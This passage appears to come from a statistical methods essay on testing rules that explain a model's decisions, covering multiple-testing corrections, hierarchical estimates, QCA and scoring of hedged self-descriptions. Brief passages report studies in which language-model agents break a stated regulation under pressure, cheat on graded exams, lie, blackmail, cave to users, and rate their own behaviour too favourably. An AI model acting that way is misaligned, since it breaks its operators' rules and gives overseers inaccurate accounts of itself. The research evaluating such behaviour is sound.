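| Rule | Exceptions | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
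|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 0.0013 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| B | 12 | 0.0051 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| C | 11 | 0.0171 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| D | 11 | 0.0171 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| E | 10 | 0.0480 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| F | 9 | 0.113 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| G | 8 | 0.228 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| H | 7 | 0.392 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| I | 6 | 0.584 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
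| J | 4 | 0.893 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without any correction, the tester would refute five rules, A to E.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each rule needs a p-value of at most 0.05/10, or 0.005. Only A meets this threshold, and B narrowly misses it. The chance that at least one of several things happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so the risk of any false refutation is at most 10 × 0.005, or 5%, however the tests are related. *TextSeal* (2026) uses the same inequality in a detector of AI-written text, to cap the risk of falsely accusing a human writer.

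Holm's method first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10. If that refutes the rule, the next smallest p-value only has to meet a limit of 0.05/9, the one after that 0.05/8, and so on until a p-value exceeds its limit. Here the method refutes A and B and stops at C.

The guarantee still holds with the relaxed limits. Suppose eight of the ten rules are really within their allowance. When Holm's method reaches the first of those eight, it has refuted at most the other two, so it is still dividing 0.05 by eight or more. A false refutation therefore requires at least one of the eight p-values to be 0.05/8 or less, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Since Holm's method never refutes fewer rules than Bonferroni's, the main reason to use Bonferroni's is that it makes a test easier to plan.

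Benjamini and Hochberg's method sets each rule's limit by multiplying 0.05/10 by the rule's position in the list. The tester finds the last rule whose p-value is within its limit, then refutes that rule and every rule above it. Here that rule is D, which has a limit of 0.020. The method therefore refutes four rules, including C, even though C's p-value exceeds its own limit of 0.015.

It refutes more because it promises less. Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of making any false refutation, while Benjamini–Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of refuted rules that are really within their allowance. (The share counts as zero if the tester refutes nothing.)

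That average is over many repetitions of the whole study, so it doesn't limit the share of false refutations in any one study. If all ten rules are within their allowance, every refutation is false, and any list of refuted rules is 100% wrong. The method then guarantees only that such a list appears in no more than 5% of studies. People easily read more into the average than this. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which tests many series of preference questions for each model, takes 5% control to mean that at most about 5% of the series it declares coherent should be false discoveries.

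Software usually reports adjusted p-values, which the tester can compare directly with 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, divides it by its rank, and then lowers the result to match any smaller one further down the list. That gives C and D the same adjusted value, 0.043. Holm's adjustment can also produce ties, as in *evalci* (2026), where three comparisons between models all came out at 0.065. An adjusted p-value is fine for deciding whether to reject a rule, but it is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is against that particular rule.

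### Which correction for which claim?

If a regulator names one rule before the test and wants a verdict on that rule, the ordinary 5% level is enough, even if the tester also checks other rules. If the regulator instead picks the worst-looking of 40 rules and accuses the lender of lying about it, Holm's method is the right one, because the aim is to avoid even one false accusation.

Benjamini–Hochberg suits a tester who wants a list of suspect rules to investigate and can accept a few mistakes in it. The length of the list is a poor estimate of how many of an explainer's rules fail, although the method is also the natural choice for a report on that number. Suppose that ten of the 40 rules have exception rates of 50% and the other 30 are exactly at their allowance. With 20 cases per rule and no correction, the tester would on average refute 5.9 of the ten bad rules and 1.4 of the others.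 The tester would then have refuted 18% of the rules when 25% are bad, and about one in five of the refutations would be false. A correction removes most of the false refutations but shortens the list further.

If the lender claims that all 40 rules hold because every one passed the test for support, no correction is necessary. A single bad rule would make that claim false, but that rule has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the lender instead tests 40 rules and advertises only the ones that pass, undeserved passes accumulate just as false refutations do. With all 40 rules exactly at their allowance, the chance of at least one undeserved pass is 76%. Under a Bonferroni correction, a rule would need 20 conforming cases out of 20 to pass.

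A correction can also change a verdict from "refuted" to "undecided", as Holm's does for C, D and E, but never to "supported". In the main group of 16 tests in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), seven were significant before correction and six remained significant after Holm's.

That paper groups tests for correction by the claims they support, "not by convenience". The grouping matters because a tester who splits 40 rules into eight groups of five can use a limit of 0.01 instead of 0.00125. If the published claim is about the lender's rules as a whole, all 40 belong in one group.

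### What the corrections cost

For 40 rules, the Bonferroni limit for each p-value is 0.00125. With 20 cases and a 30% allowance, 13 exceptions have a p-value of 0.00128, just above the limit, so the critical count rises from 10 to 14. The table shows how much this reduces the power to refute a rule that the model breaks half the time.

| Cases per rule | Critical count, one rule | Power | Critical count, 40 rules | Power for each rule |
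|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.59 | 14 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 21 | 0.90 | 26 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 39 | 0.99 | 45 | 0.86 |

At 20 cases the corrected test is close to useless. It is also oddly sensitive to the number of rules. With 39 rules instead of 40, the limit rises just enough for 13 exceptions to refute a rule, and the power doubles to 0.13.

Benjamini–Hochberg helps only if many rules are bad. With 40 rules of 20 cases each, 13 exceptions are enough to refute a rule if at least two rules have that many, and 12 are enough if at least five rules do. If the model broke each of the 40 rules half the time, the method would usually refute every rule with 11 or more exceptions, so its power would be about 0.4. If only one rule were bad, its power would be little better than Bonferroni's.

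More cases per rule solve the problem, but testing 40 rules on 100 cases each takes 4,000 applications. If the tester can run only 800, testing fewer rules works better. Spreading 800 applications over all 40 rules gives 20 cases per rule and a power of 0.06. If the tester instead picks eight rules in advance and gives each 100 cases, the corrected critical count is 43 and the power is 0.93. If every rule were bad, the first plan would refute about two rules and the second about seven.

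If the tester checks only eight of the 40 rules, nobody learns anything about the other 32, and a lender that knows which eight to expect could fix just those. The tester should choose rules that matter to applicants and keep the choice from the lender until the model is frozen for testing. Choosing at random would also work and would allow a rough estimate for all 40.

### Estimating all the rates together

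A hierarchical model keeps all 40 rules and uses the data from all of them to estimate each rule's exception rate. It works like the beta-binomial model for paraphrases, except that the common distribution of exception rates covers rules instead of scenarios. Each rule's estimate moves from its observed share of exceptions towards the average, and it moves further if the rule has few cases. Statisticians call this partial pooling, or shrinkage.

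Suppose the 40 counts suggest a Beta distribution with parameters 5 and 15, which has an average of 25%. In effect, each rule starts with 20 imaginary cases containing five exceptions:

estimated rate = (5 + k) ÷ (20 + n)

| Rule | Observed rate | Probability above 30%, rule alone | Estimated rate, all rules together | Probability above 30%, all rules together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan rule (7 in 20) | 35% | 72% | 30% | 48% |
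| Rule A (13 in 20) | 65% | 99.9% | 45% | 98% |

The "alone" column uses a uniform prior. Rule A still looks bad after shrinkage, but less extreme, which makes sense because the worst of many observed rates is probably partly due to bad luck. The fitted distribution also estimates that 28% of rules are above the allowance, or about 11 of the 40, although the corrected tests might refute only one or two of them.

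Evaluators of language models increasingly use hierarchical models. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that partial pooling gives more stable estimates than either combining all items or treating each one separately, especially when some items have much more data than others. In an example in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), one of three tasks had few questions, and an ordinary bootstrap missed a real difference between the two models being compared. A beta-binomial hierarchical model with prior information reduced the noise from the small task.

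The objection to using this for an accusation is that the verdict on one rule depends on the others. A lender could fairly complain that its loan rule looks worse because its mortgage rules are bad, or a bad rule could go undetected because 39 good ones lower its estimate. The common distribution is also an assumption. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) fitted models with and without partial pooling to results on five tasks. It chose the hierarchical (partially pooled) model by cross-validation, which scores a model on data left out of the fitting. Five tasks are few for learning a distribution, so 40 rules are a better basis.

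*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) presents a method that uses what tasks have in common, such as the same automatic scorer, to make estimates more precise. Its intervals remain valid even if the tasks differ. A separate test with Holm's correction is still the safer choice for publicly claiming that one particular rule fails, while the hierarchical model is better for describing the whole set of rules.

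### Twelve purchasing agents, 25 trials at a time

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) faced these problems on a large scale in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, an experiment in which twelve language models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. Each model's instructions mentioned an environmental regulation under which large purchases should go to certified suppliers, who charged nearly twice as much as the others. The researchers varied the wording of the regulation, the size of the fine and the pressure from staff, and ran each condition 25 times. Any choice of an uncertified supplier counted as an exception. The experiment tested compliance rather than faithfulness, because the rule came from the researchers and not from the models' own explanations, but exceptions are counted the same way in both.

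Twenty-five trials give only an imprecise estimate of the exception rate in a single condition. Okamoto and colleagues describe the 95% interval as roughly 20 percentage points wide, which is about right for rates near 0% or 100%, but at 50% it is 36 points wide. The basic design alone tested 12 models in 12 conditions each. With a Bonferroni correction for those 144 combinations, refuting a rule that allows 30% exceptions would take 17 exceptions in 25 trials. A model that broke the rule half the time would reach that count only 5% of the time.

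To handle this, they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction within each family of related tests when comparing conditions. For claims about a model, they pooled its trials across all conditions, which gave 3,019 to 5,337 trials per model and intervals 1.9 to 3.2 percentage points wide. The pooled compliance rates ranged from 28.7% for GLM 4.7 to 88.6% for GPT-OSS, so the ranking of most models is clear.

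The pooled rate is harder to interpret. "GPT-OSS usually complies" is true when the study's conditions are pooled. But when the fine was small and a staff member cited an urgent deadline, with no extra instruction to obey the law, GPT-OSS complied only 9% of the time, and no other model did better. The researchers report each model separately because an average would hide how much the models differ, but averaging across conditions can hide equally large differences.

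The narrow intervals also apply only to the conditions in the study, just as running one application repeatedly provides little information about other applicants. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Counting all 400 runs as independent made the standard error 2.9 times too small for performance on new tasks. Likewise, testing 40 rules on 20 cases each gives 800 observations of those 40 rules, but only 40 observations of how the lender's rules tend to perform.

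### Rules that share applicants

One applicant with a missed payment, a low income and a short job history can count as a case for three rules. Sharing the case saves money, but approving that applicant adds an exception to all three rules.

When rules share cases, the expected number of false refutations is still about two in 40, but they occur in clusters. In the extreme case where all 40 rules apply to exactly the same applicants, the chance of any false refutation drops to 5%, but when it happens, all 40 rules are falsely refuted at once.

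In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) measured a milder version of this problem. In a simulation, four equally good models answered the same 400 questions, and each of the six pairs was tested separately. The chance of finding at least one false difference was 19%, compared with 26% if the tests had been independent. A Bonferroni correction reduced it to 4%. In real results from six small models on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after either a Bonferroni or a Holm correction.

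Both of those corrections stay valid however the rules overlap. The standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg requires the tests to be independent or to have a suitable kind of positive dependence, but two rules can conflict. If the lender says that it usually declines people with missed payments and usually approves homeowners, approving a homeowner with a missed payment is an exception to the first rule and fits the second. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any dependence, but for 40 rules it divides every limit by a further 4.3.

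### Choices made after seeing the data

A tester with only one rule can still run many tests without noticing. Two possible allowances, three ways of coding ambiguous letters and four subgroups of applicants give 24 possible verdicts. If the verdicts were independent, a rule exactly at its allowance would fail at least one test 71% of the time. The tests overlap, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

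Testing a rule on subgroups is the easiest way to get a misleading result. Suppose a model approves applicants of every kind at a rate of exactly 30%. If the tester divides 100 applicants into five groups of 20, the chance that at least one group has ten or more approvals is 22%. A lender looking for a favorable result has a 17% chance of finding a group with two or fewer approvals, which would count as support if that group were considered alone.

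Coding choices can reverse a verdict even in a very large sample. Okamoto and colleagues left out trials in which a model named no supplier. Nemotron 3 named none in 12.7% of its trials and broke the rule in 27.4% of the rest. With more than 3,000 trials, that rate would support a rule that allows 30% exceptions. If the same share of unclear answers applied to the pooled trials and the tester counted them as exceptions, the rate would be about 37% and the data would refute the rule. Either coding is defensible, and the researchers say theirs gives an upper bound on compliance.

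Trying several allowances can mislead readers if a tester fails to refute a rule at 30%, switches to 20%, and reports only the second result. Reporting the lower bound on the exception rate reduces this risk because a single bound covers every allowance.

The correction should cover everything the tester tried, unless the tester fixed these choices in advance or checked the result on new applicants. *evalci* compares nine models and highlights the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, but it corrects for all 36 possible pairs because leaving out unreported comparisons is a common error.

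### The argument over qualitative comparative analysis

Social scientists have argued for years about the same danger in qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), a family of methods that Charles Ragin introduced. A researcher codes a few dozen cases, such as countries or counties, on several conditions and looks for combinations whose cases nearly all have the same outcome. A common threshold is 85%, which allows up to 15% of the cases to be exceptions. Five yes-or-no conditions make 32 combinations, so a study that reports three combinations may have tested 32.

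Hug, in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, accepted using the method (QCA) to test deterministic hypotheses with error-free data, but argued that using it to search for patterns leads to problematic inferences. Braumoeller (2015), in *Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, proposed a permutation test to show how easily chance could produce a pattern. He applied the test to a study of protest movements in the Arab Spring and found that even very strong QCA results could plausibly be due to chance.

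The published code, *A Simple Permutation Test for Type I Error in fsQCA*, shuffles the outcomes among the cases 10,000 times and counts the counterexamples each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles with no more counterexamples than the real data. By default, the code then applies Holm's correction for every combination in the original analysis, including those the researcher didn't report.

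Suppose that six of the 20 loan applicants are young, rent their homes and have new jobs, and that the model declined all six. The rule "the model declines such people" then has no counterexamples. But the model declined 13 of the 20 applicants overall, and if we shuffle the decisions, all six are declined 4.4% of the time. Three yes-or-no features make eight combinations, and correcting for all eight raises the p-value to 0.35, so the pattern could easily be luck.

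Gibson and Vann (2018), in *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, thought that Braumoeller relied too much on the consistency threshold. In their simulations, requiring more cases per combination protected against spurious results better than the threshold did, and each extra case roughly halved the odds of such a result. Their own test generates 2,000 random datasets that match the original data in size and in the frequency of each condition, and records how often QCA returns any result.

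They tried it on data about Tea Party rallies in Florida's 67 counties, using five conditions. At the default settings, which accept a combination found in a single county, about 94% of the random datasets produced a result. Requiring at least three counties and 90% consistency cut that to about 6%. They call the remaining result non-spurious at the 1% level, which is hard to reconcile with the 6% figure. They also chose the new settings after seeing the first analysis.

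Rohlfing and Schneider (2014), defending QCA against an earlier round of criticism, agreed that robustness tests were still the exception, but blamed how people used the method rather than the method itself. *Often Trusted But Never (Properly) Tested* disagrees with critics who rely on simulations and with defenders who reject artificial data, and argues that judging the method's correctness requires artificial data.

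Part of the dispute over the two tests arises because they measure different things. A 94% false-alarm rate is a serious problem for the default settings, but it isn't the probability that the Florida finding is random. The combination that survived the stricter settings covered six counties, all of which had rallies, while only 19 of the 67 counties did. Shuffling the outcomes would produce six out of six about once in 3,700 tries. Multiplying that probability by 32 combinations still gives a p-value of only 0.009, so this combination is probably not noise.

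## Does a rule that survives the test explain anything?

A rule can survive the test without explaining anything. If the loan model declines 75% of all applicants and ignores missed payments, a large enough test will still support "I usually decline applicants with a missed payment" at a 30% allowance. The rule is true, but an applicant who clears up her payment record and applies again will have the same 25% chance of approval as before.

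Even a rule without exceptions can explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon: all men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant. A tester could check a million such men without finding an exception, but the pills would not be the reason they didn't get pregnant. Salmon argued that irrelevant details are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

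### Comparing with applicants who have clean records

Salmon called a factor statistically relevant if knowing about it changes the probability of the outcome. The tester can check this for the loan rule by also submitting applications from people without a missed payment and comparing the two refusal rates.

Brin, Motwani and Silverstein (1997), in *Beyond Market Baskets*, show how a rule can mislead without this comparison. In their invented grocery data, 25 of every 100 baskets contain tea, and 20 of those 25 (80%) also contain coffee, so it is true that tea buyers usually buy coffee. But 70 of the other 75 baskets (93%) also contain coffee, so tea buyers are less likely than other customers to buy it.

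They recommend a chi-squared test, which compares the four counts with those expected if the two purchases were unrelated. With 100 baskets, the statistic would be 3.7, just under the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 1,000 baskets in the same proportions, it would be 37.

For small groups, Fisher's exact test is safer. The loan model declined 13 of 20 applicants with a missed payment. If it also declined seven of 20 applicants with clean records, the one-sided p-value would be 0.056, and if it declined six, 0.028. With groups this small, the test can therefore detect only a large gap, here 35 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 60% to 75%, the tester would need about 120 applications in each group.

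A gap in refusal rates doesn't show that missed payments caused the refusals. Suppose the model uses only income, refusing 90% of applicants with low incomes and 30% of the rest. If 75% of applicants with a missed payment have low incomes, but only 25% of those with clean records do, the model will refuse 75% of the first group and 45% of the second, even though missed payments played no part in its decisions.

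A missed payment can also affect the model's decisions without producing a gap in refusal rates. Suppose a missed payment raises the refusal rate from 70% to 90% for applicants with low incomes and from 30% to 50% for everyone else. If the tester's applicants with missed payments tend to be richer (25% have low incomes, against 75% of those with clean records), the model will refuse 60% of both groups.

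Comparing applicants with similar incomes would expose both illusions. Salmon's method was to keep dividing a population until no further factor changed the probability of the outcome. Dividing people by sex, for example, shows that the pill makes a difference for women but not for men. But a tester can only divide by recorded factors, and even a complete set of such comparisons can fail to show the direction of causation. Salmon later gave up trying to define causes by statistics alone.

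### Changing one line of an application

The tester can submit the same application to a model twice, once with the missed payment and once without it. If the decisions differ, income can't be the reason, because it is the same in both applications.

However, the edit also changes the wording, which can itself change a model's answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. Without that comparison, the 14.9% would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

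They recommend comparing every targeted edit with a harmless rewording that changes a similar share of the text. When they reanalysed an earlier study of medical models this way, only five of 120 tests showed a significant effect. The method can still detect real effects, since they used it to find a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

For the loan rule, the tester would delete the missed payment from one copy of each application and reword an unrelated line in another. The direction of the changes in decisions matters as well as their number. If the missed payment counts against applicants, deleting it should turn refusals into approvals much more often than the reverse.

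A count of changed decisions can also miss an effect. If an applicant has a missed payment and heavy debts, deleting the missed payment might lower the probability of refusal from 95% to 85%. The decision will usually stay the same, even though the missed payment made refusal more likely. Yang and colleagues found that measures based on the model's output probabilities were much more powerful than counts of changed answers.

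### Same behaviour, opposite verdicts

Suppose two explainers each approve 25% of applicants with a missed payment. One says "I always decline them" and the other says "I usually decline them". The tester checks 500 of these cases for each explainer and finds 125 exceptions. This refutes the first rule but supports the second, if the test allows exceptions in up to 30% of cases.

That is fair to the applicants, because the first explainer told them something false. It becomes a problem when someone uses the share of refuted rules to compare explainers. Suppose a person and a model each state 40 rules and break each one in 25% of cases. The person says "usually" in 32 rules and "always" in eight, while the model says "usually" in eight and "always" in 32. With 20 cases per rule, the tester will almost certainly refute each "always" rule but has a 1.4% chance of refuting each "usually" rule.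 On average, about 21% of the person's rules and 80% of the model's will fail, although the two follow their rules equally often.

People and models seem to hedge to different degrees. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared the advice people and models gave to quiz-takers they were trying to persuade. The people used hedging words roughly 40% more often, and the models used many more maximizers, such as "absolutely". The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3, which are now old, and persuading someone is a different task from describing oneself. Still, a tester who compares people with models should count hedges before comparing refutation rates.

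The tester's own procedure can also remove hedges, as Mittal's questionnaire probably did. Having a model summarise long explanations might do the same. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) points out that changing a past-tense finding to the present tense broadens it, because the original was only about a particular sample. A summary could likewise turn "I declined most of these applicants" into "I decline such applicants".

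### A score that takes the hedge into account

One remedy is to treat each rule as a forecast. The tester assigns the hedge a number q, the probability that the explainer will follow the rule in any one case, and scores every case:

score = ln(q) if the behaviour fits the rule, or ln(1 − q) if it is an exception

This is the logarithmic score. It is never above zero, and higher is better. If the exception rate is e, the average score is (1 − e) × ln(q) + e × ln(1 − q). That average is highest when q equals 1 − e, so an explainer lowers its average score if it exaggerates or hedges too much.

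In the table, "usually" means 0.77, the figure from Duan and colleagues, and "always" means 0.99. The last row shows the score for a rule that gives exactly the right percentage.

| Stated rule | No exceptions | 5% | 10% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Usually" (0.77) | −0.26 | −0.32 | −0.38 | −0.56 | −0.68 |
| "Always" (0.99) | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.47 | −1.16 | −1.62 |
| Exact percentage | 0 | −0.20 | −0.33 | −0.56 | −0.65 |

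At a 25% exception rate, "usually" does about as well as any rule could, and "always" does about twice as badly. When there are no exceptions, "always" does better, so an explainer that adds "usually" to everything scores worse on rules without exceptions. The two words score equally at an exception rate of about 7%.

With seven exceptions in 20, the loan model's "usually" rule scores −0.68. A prediction that the model declines about half of these applicants would score −0.69, so on these data the rule is hardly more informative than a coin toss.

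The scores depend heavily on the number assigned to "always". People take it to mean 91% or 98% on average, depending on the survey, though it literally means 100%.

| "Always" read as | Average score at 25% exceptions | "Always" beats "usually" if the exception rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | −0.67 | 15% |
| 0.98 | −0.99 | 9% |
| 0.99 | −1.16 | 7% |
| 0.999 | −1.73 | 5% |

A rule that gives its prediction a probability of exactly 1 scores minus infinity after a single exception. The exact probability chosen for "usually" matters much less. When 25% of cases are exceptions, any value from 0.70 to 0.84, the range of the survey averages, gives a score between −0.56 and −0.59.

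The Brier score is less sensitive to the choice of number. It squares the difference between q and the outcome (1 if the behaviour fits the rule and 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better and no case can score worse than 1. At 25% exceptions, "usually" averages 0.19, while "always" averages 0.24 if the tester reads it as 0.98 and 0.25 if they read it as 1. The gap between the two words is fairly small, so anyone who thinks a broken "always" is a serious fault may prefer the logarithmic score.

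Some explainers are also harder to predict than others. At a 25% exception rate, stating the exact percentage scores only −0.56, while an explainer that never makes exceptions can score 0. To compare how well two explainers describe themselves, the tester should subtract each one's score from the best possible score at its observed exception rate. The loan model falls short by 0.037. This is a small gap, since chance alone would make a correctly hedged rule fall short by about 0.025 on average in a 20-case test.

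Under any scoring rule, a forecast based only on the base rate can score as well as the model's rule. If the lender declines 75% of all applicants, a forecaster who knows only that figure will score −0.56 on applicants with a missed payment, the same as the model's "usually". The tester should therefore also report how much the model's rule improves on a forecast made without it. Normalised simulatability gain makes a similar comparison, using accuracy instead of a score.

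### Could another model have written the rule?

Asking for a percentage avoids having to interpret a hedge. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did this on a large scale in *Strangers to Themselves*, testing nine models from six labs. They tested three of the models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both with and without reasoning, which made twelve entries.

The nine evaluations covered demographic bias, caving in to users, factual knowledge, cheating on a graded exam, misuse of tools, lying under pressure, two kinds of behaviour in customer service, and actions such as blackmail. Each measured how often a model behaved in a certain way under different conditions. The test of caving in, for example, measured how often the model dropped a correct answer after the user objected, with each academic subject as a separate condition.

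The researchers then asked each model, "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you ...?" They measured the correlation between the predicted and actual rates across conditions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly with the behaviour. They assigned a correlation of 0 to any model that gave the same answer for every condition.

| Whose answers, and about whom | Given a description | Given the exact test items |
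|---|---|---|
| The model's, about itself | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| The model's, about capable AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.28 |
| Other models', each about itself | +0.10 | +0.35 |

Seeing the test items helped predict the model's behaviour, but asking the model about itself did not. Other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour better than its own answers did, and their measured behaviour alone predicted it better still, at +0.53. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never cave in on any subject, but its actual rates varied and correlated with the other models' rates at +0.37.

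Several further checks support the same conclusion. Each model's item-informed answers correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour. When the researchers showed models a record of their own past behaviour, the models' predictions correlated at +0.19 with their behaviour in the remaining conditions, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records correlated at +0.28. The models gave much the same predictions when asked again, so random variation in their answers doesn't explain the weak results.

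Asking models about "you" rather than AI agents in general did change the level of their estimates. On the six evaluations where a high rate was harmful, their estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they had only a description, and nine points lower when they could see the test items. A model that rates itself too favorably in this way might say "almost always" about a good habit when "usually" would be accurate.

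The study's test of factual knowledge was limited because models find the same subjects hard, which left almost nothing specific to any one model for it to know. In the long agentic tasks, even the item-informed question described only the starting situation. The frontier models' self-reports were no better than the smaller models', but the interval was too wide to rule out a modest improvement. The researchers fixed 13 predictions before scoring the final test data. Nine held, including the central finding that removing "you" from the question does not worsen results; one held partly, and three failed.

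Correlation also measures something different from a test of one rule, since a model could rank its weak subjects badly and still give a roughly correct overall rate. But the item-informed self-predictions missed the actual rates by 23 percentage points on average. With an error that large, a model could predict a 48% exception rate when the actual rate is 25%.

Mayne and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. A model's own explanations helped predictors slightly more than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger, and they take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. This is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's result. A model explaining one decision may have access to what it has just computed, but Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a rate across many situations is different, since no single run contains it. A "usually" rule is a claim about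 such a rate, so their result seems more relevant here.

Training might help. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models could learn to predict the behaviour in the records. But the training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training.

A rule that holds for most lenders is still useful to an applicant, wherever the model learned it, but it is poor evidence that the model can describe its own unusual behavior, which outsiders can't guess. To check for self-knowledge, the tester can ask several other models what lenders usually do after a missed payment and test their rules on the same 20 applications. If those rules do equally well, the loan model's success doesn't show any special knowledge of itself.

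A stronger check is to give the model a habit that nobody could guess. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned models to make choices according to fixed weights on different attributes, estimated the weights they had actually learned from 5,000 choices, and asked the models to report them. The researchers also put the same questions to the original models to measure how well they could answer from general knowledge. The paper's title, "LLMs Can Describe Complex Internal Processes that Drive Their Decisions", states a more optimistic conclusion than Blandfort and Pawar's.

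### Errors, hidden conditions or chance?

A rule that passes all these checks still leaves its exceptions unexplained. The sociologist Stanley Lieberson raised this objection in 2001 to Ragin's phrase "almost always sufficient". He called the phrase an oxymoron, because a condition is sufficient only if the outcome always follows. More seriously, he argued that Ragin had no way to tell whether the exceptions were errors in the data or signs that the condition only makes the outcome more likely.

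In *The set theoretic analysis of probabilistic regularities with fsQCA, QCApro and CNA*, Cooper and Glaesser (2016) reply with three invented societies. In each, 900 of 1,000 people with high academic ability get a degree, and nobody else does. In society A, all 1,000 finish school, but only the 900 with higher marks go to university. In society B, all 1,000 go to university, and 100 drop out. In society C, a lottery gives university places to 900 of the 1,000.

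"People with high ability usually get a degree" is equally true in all three societies, so counting exceptions can't distinguish them. But we know that each person had a 90% chance only in society C. In society A, an unrecorded factor such as private tutoring may have determined every outcome, making a degree certain for some people and impossible for others. Cooper and Glaesser therefore recommend writing "90% of such people get a degree" unless the researcher knows that a random process is at work. In that case, the researcher can say that high ability is sufficient to raise each person's probability to 90%, which avoids the oxymoron.

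This answers Lieberson only in part. It gives "almost always sufficient" a clear meaning, but the invented data contain no measurement errors. Cooper and Glaesser acknowledge that separating such errors from chance in real data needs further work. They propose investigating how the outcome comes about, which a sociologist can do only by following individual cases.

When the rule describes a model, a tester can rerun the cases. After checking the seven approvals for coding errors, the tester submits those seven applications five more times each. If every applicant had the same 35% chance of approval, a given applicant would be approved all five times only about 0.5% of the time. If the model approves all seven every time, something in the applications determines the outcome, as in society A, and "usually" stands in for an unstated condition such as self-employment.

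If the approvals instead move at random among the 20 applicants, the model works something like a lottery, and no extra condition would improve the rule. Salmon accepted that in a truly random process, the same facts explain both the likely outcome and the unlikely one.

Such a rule can fail the test and still be as complete as any rule could be. In another of Cooper and Glaesser's examples, everyone who finishes school enters a lottery for university in which 60% win, and nobody else can go. "People who finish school usually go to university" has a 40% exception rate, so a large enough test that allows 30% exceptions would refute it. But finishing school raises a person's chance from zero to 60%, and which finishers get in depends only on the lottery.
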